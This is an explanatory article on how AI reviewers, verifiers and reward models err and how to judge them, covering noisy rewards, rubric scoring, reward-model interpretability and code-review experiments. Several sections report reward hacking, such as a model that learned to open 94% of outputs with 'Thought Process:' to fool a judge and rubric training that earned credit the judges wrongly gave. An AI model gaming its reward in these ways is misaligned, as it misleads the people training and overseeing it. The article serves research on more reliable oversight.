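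rate of change of p = −η × (gap ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Everything on the right except the gap is positive, so the sign of the gap determines the direction. Wrong answers die out if the gap is above zero and take over if it is below zero. The model learns nothing if the gap is zero. Rad and colleagues saw the same three outcomes when they trained a model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards.

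As long as the gap is positive, in their equation the model reaches the same final accuracy as it would with a perfect reviewer, but later. False rejections slow the last stretch of training. Doubling a long training run cuts the remaining share of wrong answers to a quarter if the reviewer never rejects right answers, but only to half if it sometimes does.

Models can still learn with a surprising amount of this noise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a gap of only 0.2. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the 500-problem test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were clean. But a different model collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though the formula gives a larger gap, 0.4. Real training runs also have a fixed budget, so slower learning often means a worse model at the end.

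The gap is also too crude for choosing a reviewer outside training. The two web-agent reviewers have similar gaps, but one rejects more than a fifth of valid work and the other accepts almost a third of failures. A company charging a customer's card would choose differently from one drafting an email. Even in training, the two types of error have slightly different effects. With the gap held at 0.3, the Python model reached 16.0% when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances.

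### Errors that depend on the answer

The derivation assumes that the reviewer's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right, not on other features such as its format or opening words.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, a gap of 0.88 between the two rates. It accepts any answer that opens with a certain phrase, and 2% of the wrong answers do. A wrong answer with the phrase earns a reward of 1, while a right answer without it earns 0.90 on average, so the gap for these answers is −0.1. Training therefore makes the phrase more common, and the false acceptance rate rises from 2% towards 100%. The developer measured that rate correctly before training, but could not have predicted the rise from it.

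Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to pass answers that opened as if they were about to reason. When a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In a controlled experiment, training with a checker that passed wrong answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. A wrong answer with that trigger receives an average reward of 0.5, less than a right answer receives.

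Making the reviewer write out its reasoning would not necessarily prevent this. In another study in the survey, simple patterns fooled text-writing verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that return only a score resisted them. Scores can still be gamed, however, as models have learned to do with process reward models. The survey concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency, which complicates both positions. Developers therefore need to test their reviewers with deliberate attacks as well as count the reviewers' mistakes.

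### Accuracy and cost of reasoning before a verdict

A reviewer may give better verdicts if it reasons before deciding. Supporters of the error-rate view can accept this, because they can let the reviewer reason and then keep only the verdict. They need to know whether the reasoning lowers error rates enough to justify the extra computation.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models as judges with reasoning switched on and off. Overall, reasoning added about 10 percentage points of accuracy for less than twice the computation. The largest model improved from 60% to 79% on difficult comparisons of chat answers, but by only one point on easy ones. On reasoning tasks, it improved from 77% to 96%. With reasoning on, it was also less easily distracted by irrelevant claims, such as a note that 90% of people preferred one of the answers.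 On safety questions, however, a written rubric without reasoning worked better than reasoning did, at 95% against 88%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made similar comparisons and found that reasoning clearly helped in mathematics and coding, but helped little or not at all on safety and factual knowledge. Some verdicts got worse because the judge's reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations. Reasoning used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), depending on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small program to select which comparisons the judge should reason about. On data like the program's training data, this matched the accuracy of reasoning every time, with about half the computation.

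Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, compared one-word verdicts with verdicts after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Each judge made 64,824 judgments in each setting. Four of the 13 judges they tested both ways show the range:

| Judge | Accuracy, one-word verdict | Accuracy, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 89.55% | 87.17% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 87.93% |
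| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.45% | 86.62% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 43.15% | 65.53% |

For mathematics, eight of the 13 judges did better without reasoning, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The likely explanation is that Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, so they mostly had to check for a match instead of working out the answer themselves. On general tasks, which depend more on common sense, reasoning helped eight of the 13 judges, in one case raising accuracy on a test of pronouns from 71% to 95%.

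The benefit of more reasoning also depends on the model. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges a reference proof and compared their pass or fail decisions with human grades. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the humans 84% of the time at both its default and high reasoning settings, although the high setting cost four times as much. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% at its lowest setting to 84% at its highest. It cost $0.0016 a proof, compared with $0.162 for Claude Opus 4.7, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

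When a reviewer chooses among many candidate answers, computation spent on reviewing can't be used to produce more candidates. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured this tradeoff for competition mathematics. Scoring 32 candidates without text took 2% of the computation needed to write them, while a verifier that wrote out its reasoning took more than 150%. Part of the difference arose because the verifier that wrote text was about twenty times larger. Choosing by scores alone did worse than taking the most common answer. Combining the two methods beat written verification at moderate compute budgets, but written verification did better when the budget was large enough.

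Average accuracy can also hide how well a reviewer performs when wrongful rejections must be rare, which matters a great deal to people whose work is rejected. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested models that block unsafe text and found that reasoning improved overall accuracy. But when they set the threshold so that a fine-tuned model blocked at most 1% of safe text, it caught 40.0% of unsafe text without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. As the model reasoned, it became more confident in its mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. In one example, its estimated probability that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. A stricter threshold can't remove such mistakes without also removing correct verdicts that the model holds with the same confidence.

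So reasoning is worthwhile when the reviewer has to work something out, but often wasteful when it only has to match or recognize something. None of these studies tested whether the reasoning would help anyone else, and a reviewer could improve its verdicts by reasoning and still produce text that nobody could check.

### Rejections that nobody examined

Reviewers can be judged by their error rates only if someone measures those rates, and false rejections are particularly easy to miss. Faulty work that a reviewer passes may cause a visible failure later, but sound work that it rejects is usually discarded. In training, that rejected work looks exactly like a wrong answer.

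*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the audit mentioned earlier, in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses turned out to be correct. The researchers had a model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and kept the properly formatted ones that a widely used checker had marked wrong. Two other language models then reassessed these, and the researchers counted a response as correct only if both models marked it correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 responses that passed and disagreed with the models' verdict on only one.

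The 38.5% is a share of the checker's rejections. The false rejection rate, which is the share of right answers that the checker rejected, may have been only a little over 10%, because the model wrote about a million responses and the checker passed most of them. A developer could find that rate tolerable without suspecting that more than a third of the rejections were mistakes.

The mistakes did affect training. Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 hard problems with the same checker. On average, the checker wrongly rejected about a fifth of the responses at each step. Early in training, it found no correct response for 50% of the problems, when only 35% actually had none. Because the checker rejected every response to them, the model learned nothing from many of the hard problems it could sometimes solve.

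Newer reviewers have the same weakness. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes verifiers for tasks given to AI agents. On a set of demanding command-line tasks, its verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Someone who inspected only the work they passed could not discover these rejections.

Supporters of checkable grounds can say that a reason would have quickly revealed the mathematics checker's mistake, because anyone who read that it had rejected "0.5" for not matching "1/2" would have seen the problem. But somebody would still have had to read the reason, and a developer willing to read a few hundred reasons could instead check whether a few hundred rejected answers were correct.

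### What a labelled sample needs

People who favour judging reviewers by their error rates usually reply that developers don't have to examine every rejection, because a labelled sample is enough. This is true under certain conditions, but they are harder to meet than they seem.

Measuring a reviewer's error rates takes a large sample that includes enough sound work. Only 57 of the 200 proofs in Grayzel's main test had passing grades. If a judge rejected 10% of those, its true rate of rejecting sound proofs could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. Narrowing that range to two percentage points either way would take roughly 860 sound proofs, or about 3,000 proofs in all. The 200 proofs were also too few to show which judge was best. GPT-OSS-120B led on them, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash led on the full set of 1,000. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the humans 71.5% of the time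 on the 200 proofs, so developers need both error rates, not just overall accuracy.

The labels must also be right, and any mistakes they contain must differ from the reviewer's. If the mathematics checker had supplied the labels, its false rejection rate would have been zero. Human labels are better, but they can be disputed. Grayzel had a stronger model regrade 40 proofs on which the judges and the human graders disagreed, and it agreed with the judges on 18 of them.

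Error rates have to be measured on work similar to what the reviewer sees now. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, whose mistakes were presumably harder to spot. If its false rejection rate had stayed at 10%, its reward gap between right and wrong answers would have shrunk from 0.58 to 0.07. They recommend measuring both rates on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of training. An average error rate is also less informative when errors cluster on one kind of work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), verifiers that rejected everything on their task produced at least 88% of the false rejections.

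Developers can keep their error-rate estimates current by sampling rejections during training. In one method from the survey, a small verifier rechecks about 10% of the rejections, and the developers use the result to adjust the rewards. With a checker that was biased against certain formats, the trained model scored 31.2, versus 20.4 without the adjustment. But the method failed in another study when the wrong labels followed the pattern of the model's own mistakes, even though the experimenters supplied the true error rates.

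Xu and colleagues went further and had a small model recheck every rejection. This improved the trained models by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but they did not report how often the second model passed wrong answers. Rechecking can identify a particular right answer that was rejected, which an error rate cannot do. That may not matter in training, where an adjustment that is right on average is often good enough. But an engineer with a blocked pull request has only one change to fix or defend, and knowing that the reviewer is wrong about a third of the time doesn't tell them whether it is wrong this time.

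## The view that the score itself should be made explainable

If the engineer with the blocked pull request asks for a reason, and the reviewer writes it separately from its verdict, the reason may leave out whatever decided the verdict. Some developers therefore want the reason to be part of the calculation. When a reviewer adds up marks for named qualities, a low mark lowers the total by a known amount, and nobody has to trust an account written afterwards. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical score that comes 40% from an answer's helpfulness and 60% from its length. Anyone who saw that split would notice the bias towards long answers and could adjust the model to count only helpfulness.

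### How a reward model learns to score

An ordinary reward model offers no such split. To build one from people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt, developers take a language model, swap the layer that predicts the next word for one that outputs a single number, and train it until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

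probability that people prefer A to B = e^(A's score) ÷ (e^(A's score) + e^(B's score))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the option people chose, so it is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty.

Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the gap counts. As Jiang, Bewley and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a score therefore has no clear meaning outside a comparison. The training data also leave out the reason for each choice. Suppose people preferred A because B gave a wrong date, and A happened to be longer. A model that checks dates and a model that counts words could receive the same penalty on this pair. If better answers are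 usually longer in the training data, the model that counts words could do quite well, and its scores would not reveal that it was counting words.

### Separate scores for named qualities

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, a reward model trained on eight datasets of ratings to predict 19 scores for each answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network uses the prompt to set a weight for each score. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the overall score is the weighted sum. Safety can therefore count more for a dangerous request than for a mathematics problem.

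The separate scores turned out to be biased. Most of them rose with verbosity, so long answers tended to gain marks under other headings too. The researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

adjusted score = score − (λ × verbosity score)

They chose λ for each quality so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a large reference dataset. This removes the bias on average over those data, but an answer that is long because it includes a necessary step still loses credit.

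ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models favour the better of two answers. The ordinary reward model it was built on scored 83.6, and a model with more than forty times as many parameters scored 89.3. Splitting up the score evidently didn't reduce accuracy, but the test can't show whether each of the 19 scores measures the quality it is named after.

Jiang and colleagues object that named scores also need explaining, because a low mark for correctness comes with no explanation. The qualities may also not be fully separate. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes that better answers tend to improve on several qualities at once. A low mark for coherence may therefore partly reflect a poor general impression.

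The weights can also hide the real decision. Suppose answer A gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, while B gets 0.6 and 0.8. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, A wins by 0.75 to 0.66. If they are 0.4 and 0.6, B wins by 0.72 to 0.60. The marks are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the weights, which a network sets without explanation. Developers can at least read the weights and object to them. They could also fix the weights in advance, but then safety would count as much for a question about algebra as for one about explosives.

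### A rejection worked through a rubric

A rubric replaces general qualities with a checklist for the particular prompt. A model judge marks each item, and a formula combines the marks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this one:

reward = (weights of required items present + weights of listed faults avoided) ÷ total of all weights

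Suppose someone with high blood pressure asks what to take for a headache during a cold, and the reviewer passes only answers that score at least 0.80. It marks one answer like this:

| Item | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol | 3 | Present | 3 |
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 3 | Missing | 0 |
| Warns that decongestants can raise blood pressure | 2 | Present | 2 |
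| Explains when to see a doctor | 1 | Missing | 0 |
| Fault: gives a dose above the limit on the label | 3 | Avoided | 3 |
| Total | 12 | | 8 |

The answer scores 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, and the reviewer rejects it. Explaining when to see a doctor would raise the score to 0.75, which is still too low. Adding one sentence, the ibuprofen warning, would raise it to 0.92 and reverse the verdict. The author learns what to change, and anyone who doubts the score can check whether the answer includes the warning.

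The total still doesn't show what was wrong with an answer. An answer that lacks only the ibuprofen warning scores 0.75, and so does one that contains everything required but recommends an overdose. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, criticize rubric totals because different patterns of marks can earn the same reward. They add that fixed points show how much an item should count but not how well it separates the answers under review. They instead use a statistical method for scoring exams, which treats the whole pattern of marks as evidence of one underlying quality. A model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher on average across four sets of rubrics than one trained with ordinary GRPO. However, an author can no longer work out the effect of a missing item by simple addition.

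*V-Rubrics* (2026) deals more directly with cases like the overdose. Its reward treats a serious fault as a veto that cancels the credit for everything else. That seems right for medicine, and it is just as easy to explain to the author. But a veto makes a single wrong mark much more harmful.

### Wrong marks and missing items

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often judges mark rubric items wrongly and what happens when a model trains on the results. Each of their medical and science questions had its own rubric. They compared cheaper judges with the majority vote of a reference panel of three strong models from different companies. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on 17.1% of medical items and 24.2% of science items, mostly by crediting items that the panel rejected. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on 7.9% of items in each field.

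Training made the weak judge's errors more common. The researchers checked the items the model had just begun to earn credit for, counting each by its weight. In medical training with GPT-4o-mini, the whole panel rejected 39% of this new credit early on and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

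The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Of 53,447 wrong credits, 36% were given to answers that met only part of an item, such as one of two required warnings. Another 35% were given for content the answer didn't state. In the other 29%, the judge matched the answer to the item too loosely, as a judge might by accepting "ask a pharmacist about other painkillers" as the ibuprofen warning. A single overall score from the same judge could contain as many errors without showing where they were.

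A stronger judge is the obvious remedy, and it works fairly well based on the figures for GPT-OSS-120B, though it costs much more to run. *MetaRubric* (2026) adds a test in which researchers delete the evidence for an item and have the judge mark the answer again. If the item still earns credit, the judge did not base that credit on the evidence. *RAR^2* (2026) measures the reliability of items by separating stable differences between answers from noise in the marks a judge gives the same answer. This can identify an erratic judge, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time would look reliable.

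Better marking does not help if the rubric omits something important. Suppose the answer about headaches adds the ibuprofen warning and then claims that antibiotics will cure the cold. The answer scores 0.92 and passes because no rubric item covers antibiotics.

Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem on a large scale. They compared the medical model before and after it was trained with the strong judge. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubrics preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics are the likely cause. In a sample of 12,956 rubric items, those that rewarded an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that required the judge to check for errors or unwanted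 content carried 8.6%. The evidence for this cause is only correlational, and the judges without rubrics were also models, but their overall judgments revealed what the rubrics had missed.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) responds by increasing the weight of items about what to avoid. Its judge sets each such weight so that breaking the rule lowers the score by at least as much as adding more content could raise it. This should discourage padding, but the judge chooses the weights separately for each answer, which makes them harder to defend to an author. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to improve the items themselves. Several models draft a checklist, another step keeps the items that most of them proposed, and a good reference answer must satisfy every essential item. The last check catches wrong items but not missing ones, and the majority rule may discard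 an important item that only one model proposed.

### Critiques written before the score

A reward model can also write its reasons before it scores an answer. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Critic-RM, a model built at Meta that does this. It writes a critique of the answer, and its scoring layer then takes both the answer and the critique as input.

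To train a model to critique and score answers, researchers had the base model, Llama 3.1 70B, write ten critiques of each answer, each with a grade from 1 to 10. They kept a pair of answers only if the one people preferred had the higher average grade. The base model then either merged the critiques or ranked them and kept the best two. Training focused first on writing critiques and gradually shifted to scoring.

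The version that ranked critiques scored 90.5 on RewardBench, compared with 86.4 for an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. Most of the gain came from safety, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to 94.1%, while accuracy on easy chat comparisons fell slightly. Averaging the score over 32 critiques raised the overall result to 91.0 but required far more text. Critic-RM also needed only a tenth of the training pairs to beat the ordinary model.

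These figures show that critiques can help a reward model choose well, but not that any particular critique is true or that it produced the score. The filter compared grades with people's choices, so a false criticism could pass if the grade matched those choices. The scoring layer also receives the answer itself, so the score could depend on something the critique doesn't mention.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared models' reasons with those of human experts. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred response B, partly because response A was too long and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the experts' four points, including the length and the missing name, but o3-mini's reasons matched none. It praised B for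 its emoji and for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of the experts' points that a model's reasons covered fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the reasons matched the experts', much as DeepSeek's meta-verification penalizes invented flaws in proofs. Coverage rose to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. For the larger of the two models they trained, average accuracy on two tests rose from 80.3% to 84.6%.

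They also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them. This is strong evidence that writing a critique first does not make the verdict follow from it.

Expert reasons are expensive, and a reason can be valid even if no expert thought of it. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore score a judge's reasons without any human examples to match. They check whether the claims are sound, whether they cover the important differences and whether they are enough to support the verdict. The last check assumes the worst about anything the judge leaves out. For code, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a judge chooses answer A and establishes only that A is more correct and B is clearer. B might also be better on the two other qualities,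 so the least support for A is

0.40 − 0.15 − 0.25 − 0.20 = −0.20

The reasons stated so far do not guarantee the verdict. If the judge also shows that the answers tie on the other two qualities, the support becomes 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, and A wins on the stated reasons alone.

Sun and colleagues used these scores to train judges to prefer better reasons even among correct verdicts. The share of comparisons that one small model got right in both orders of presentation rose from 45.2% to 60.0%. They also edited answers in 1,000 pairs to change an important point. The untrained judge updated its assessment of that point 64.5% of the time and the trained judge 88.9%. The trained judge's reasons therefore reflected changes in the answers more often, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not establish that the reasons reflect how the model decided. To test that, someone would have to change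 the critique but not the answer and see whether the verdict changed.

### Probing a finished reward model

Many existing reward models produce only a number, but researchers can learn what affects it by editing an answer and scoring it again. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o make the higher-scoring answer worse and the lower-scoring one better on 15 qualities, such as relevance and harmlessness, while changing as little else as possible. If an edit reverses the reward model's preference, that suggests the preference depended on what was changed.

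In one comparison, two reward models both preferred an answer that refused to reveal private information about a phone number. The first model's preference reversed when the refusal became less polite, assertive, relevant or sensitive to privacy. The second model's preference reversed only for edits to sensitivity and informativeness, so it seems to have had a better basis for the same preference. The method also revealed that one reward model scored a refusal to help with betting on dog fights higher when the refusal was rude.

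The method does not always produce an explanation. It found reversing edits for both answers in 80% of comparisons on a dataset about helpfulness, 69% on one about harmlessness, and 33% on one with much longer answers. Each comparison also requires 30 rewritten answers, which is practical for a study but not for every rejection in a training run.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose explanations directly. They tested each one by adding the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation was right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall. Even with the best explainer, both happened for at most 48% of the plausible explanations, compared with 21% for the attributes in Jiang and colleagues' method on the same reward model.

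The explanations that passed still helped find biases. They pointed to six suspicious patterns in one reward model, including a preference for padding, such as repeating in a second sentence that accuracy should be around 70%. He and colleagues retrained the model on pairs in which the worse answer had these features. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of general data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement did not depend on the explanations. *BiasReducer* (2026) avoids retraining by editing the final layer so that scores depend less on an unwanted feature, within a set limit on lost accuracy.

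Other researchers look inside the reward model. A sparse autoencoder translates a model's internal activity into a small number of active features, many of which people can name. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model so that each score can be traced to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find safety-related features in a finished reward model. The names can be doubtful. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a feature that responded to words such as "formula" and "must" but also to common function words, and does not claim that its features cause anything.

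Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested whether the parts of a score identify its causes. Each component of a reward model adds something to the internal state from which the last layer computes the score, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. In two reward models, Nadaf then swapped components' activity between preferred and rejected answers and measured how far the score moved. If the largest contributions had the largest effects, the correlation between components' rankings by contribution and by effect would be close to 1. Over about 695 pairs per model, it averaged −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for the other model.

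This is a problem for the idea that a reason only has to be part of the calculation. The contributions add up to the score exactly, but they don't show what would have changed it, because later components react to earlier ones and can compensate for them. A rubric avoids this problem in its final sum, because changing one mark while the others stay the same moves the total by exactly that item's share of the weight. But it is still uncertain what would have changed each mark, since a model decides those.

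## Whether having to give reasons makes reviewers reject more sound work

A language model reads its whole prompt before it answers, so asking for reasons can change its verdict. People who want reviewers to give checkable reasons hope the request will make them more careful, but it could also make them look for faults that aren't there. Experiments on code review suggest that reviewers reject more sound work when they have to explain their verdicts, although the latest estimate of the increase is much smaller than the first.

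### Three prompts for the same programs

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five language models short Python functions from the public collections HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each of the 737 tasks had a written requirement, a function labelled correct and a version with a bug. The models saw one function at a time and decided, without running it, whether it met the requirement.

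The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked for a short explanation of either verdict. The longest asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, a corrected program and an explanation that referred to particular lines or behaviour. Averaged over the models and collections, the false rejection rate was 41.9% for bare verdicts, 51.0% with an explanation and 60.7% with an explanation and a fix. False acceptance fell from 11.5% with the shortest prompt to 7.9% with the longest.

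Requiring GPT-4o to give an explanation and a fix along with its verdict did more harm than good on HumanEval's 164 tasks. The number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120, while the number of buggy programs it passed fell from four to none.

Asking only for an explanation had different effects on different models. It hardly changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdicts, and it made a model from Mistral reject fewer correct programs on all three collections. Also asking for a fix made every model except Llama 3.1 reject more correct programs, and Llama 3.1 was already rejecting more than 86% of them. This may be because asking for a fix implies that the program is faulty.

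### The reasons reviewers gave for rejecting correct code

The two longer prompts produced 4,190 explanations for rejecting programs labelled correct. Jin and Chen sorted them by their main complaint:

| Complaint | Share | What the reviewer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often with no input on which it fails |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The program breaks a rule that the task never stated |
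| Boundary error | 13.2% | A loop or comparison is off by one, when it is not |
| Misread requirement | 11.7% | The program does the wrong thing, because the reviewer misunderstood the task |
| All others | 12.8% | Unlikely inputs, assumed input types, imagined crashes, rounding, speed, style or something too vague to classify |

The reviewers mostly claimed that working programs did not work, and rarely complained about speed or style. Many of the logic complaints would be at level 2 or 3 of the five-level scale, where nobody can check the reason without reviewing the program again. Jin and Chen recommend that reviewers cite the clause a program violates and give an input on which it fails. This would make it easy to spot a requirement the reviewer had added, because there would be no clause to cite.

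Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare explanations with verdicts and found that some explanations contradicted their verdicts. GPT-4o's own reviews contained 61 contradictions, and in 93% of them it rejected a program and then described it as working. A developer could dismiss those rejections without looking at the code. In 88% of Gemini's 147 contradictions, it instead passed a program and then described a fault in it.

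### Tests that never ran

Farrag (November 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, after first checking the programs. The published code for MBPP defined tests for each program but never called them, so any function that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag called the tests, 26 of the 533 programs labelled correct failed. The 533 tasks covered only 91 different requirements, so each program labelled correct appeared about six times, and a reviewer could be marked wrong six times for rightly rejecting the same defective program.

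Farrag kept the programs whose labels agreed with the strongest public tests and added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks, which made 424 correct programs and 612 buggy ones. A later round of checks compared disputed programs with their written requirements and corrected more labels. The false rejection rates depend heavily on which labels are used:

| Study and labels | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
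|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, original labels | 41.9% | 51.0% | 60.7% |
| Replication, original labels | 14.9% | Not given | 20.3% |
| Replication, audited labels | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Replication, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | Not given | 5.9% |

The labels are the same in the first two rows, so the drop between them comes from the newer models and other changes in the set-up. In every row, reviewers that had to explain and fix rejected 1.4 to 1.6 times as many correct programs as reviewers that gave only a verdict, so the relative effect barely changed. The absolute increase shrank because the newer models rejected far fewer correct programs to begin with.

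On the audited programs, false rejection rose for all six models, by between 2.6 and 8.3 percentage points, while false acceptance barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%. The increase in false rejection was 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but 1.9 for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, and a stronger Qwen model showed a similar reduction, so the increase may keep shrinking as models improve.

### False rejections that were not false

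The last row of the table comes from Farrag's check of the reviewers' complaints. When asked to explain and fix, at least one reviewer had rejected each of 135 supposedly correct programs. Earlier checks had shown that 38 of these were defective. Farrag tested the rest on inputs drawn from the reviewers' explanations and the written requirements, and found 39 more defective programs. For 29 of those 39, a reviewer that rejected the program had named the actual defect. Of the remaining 58 programs, 29 had ambiguous requirements, 6 kept an earlier classification, and 23 had no defect that Farrag could find.

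One MBPP task, for example, is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labelled correct returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

This is a problem for the view that error rates are enough to judge reviewers. An error rate is only as accurate as its labels, and if the reviewer had rejected the factorial program without giving a reason, the rejection would have been counted as a mistake. Because the reviewer gave a specific reason, Farrag could test it, and found that the mistake was in the benchmark.

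But the adjudicated rates probably understate somewhat how often reviewers rejected sound programs. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that reviewers had rejected, so defects in the programs they all accepted mostly went unnoticed. Also, 22 of the 39 programs found defective failed only at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer Java can store. If those failures don't count as defects, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%. Farrag uses the audited labels for the main result and the adjudicated ones as a check.

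### What the extra rejections buy

Suppose developers submit 100 programs and 10 have bugs. At the adjudicated rates, a reviewer that gives only verdicts rejects 3.7% of the 90 correct programs, or 3.3. One that also has to explain and fix rejects 5.9%, or 5.3. Farrag works out the rest like this:

| Per 100 submissions | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
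| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 25% | 35% |
| Bugs that the explanation identifies | None | 9.9 |
| Fixes that pass the task's tests | None | 9.2 |

Requiring reasons therefore yields about nine usable fixes along with two extra false rejections. That tradeoff is well worth it for a developer who has to repair the programs, but a training process that keeps only the verdict would still have the extra false rejections and would discard the fixes.

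The tradeoff gets worse under less generous assumptions. The audited labels give 4.9 extra false rejections instead of 2.0. On the two strongest sets of tests, 85% of the fixes passed, compared with 93% overall. Fixes can also do harm. More than a quarter of those proposed for programs still considered correct after adjudication failed the tests or did not run. The bugs were also planted in short functions, where they are much easier to diagnose than in a large change to a real system. The figure for explanations comes from model judges, although they correctly classified 30 explanations that Farrag had rewritten to attribute the bug to a correct line.

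Farrag also mentions a two-step arrangement that might avoid the increase in false rejections. The reviewer would first give only a verdict, and a second call would ask for a diagnosis only if the verdict was no. The reviewer would therefore decide before seeing any request for an explanation. Nobody has tested this, and it would make it harder to argue that the stated reason had anything to do with the decision.

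### Asking for the reason before the verdict

Both studies used prompts that ask for the verdict before the reason. A model writes its answer from left to right, so an explanation cannot influence a verdict that already stands above it. The studies therefore measure what happens when a reviewer expects to justify a rejection, which is different from what happens when it works through the reasons and then decides. (Some of the newer models may have reasoned privately before answering, which blurs the distinction.)

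*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested the order directly. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. When the verdict came first, the models rejected correct modules 325 times in total and missed bugs only 59 times. The bad reasons, such as a timing rule that wasn't in the specification, resembled those in Jin and Chen's table.

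Mahmud then had the models write the reason before the verdict and told them to trace the circuit's signals step by step. For three of the weaker models, accuracy rose by 11 to 16 points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules. When Mahmud tested each change separately on those three, putting the reason first added 8 points on average. Tracing helped only when it came before the verdict. Telling the models to trace the signals afterward tripled the length of their answers and lowered accuracy by a point.

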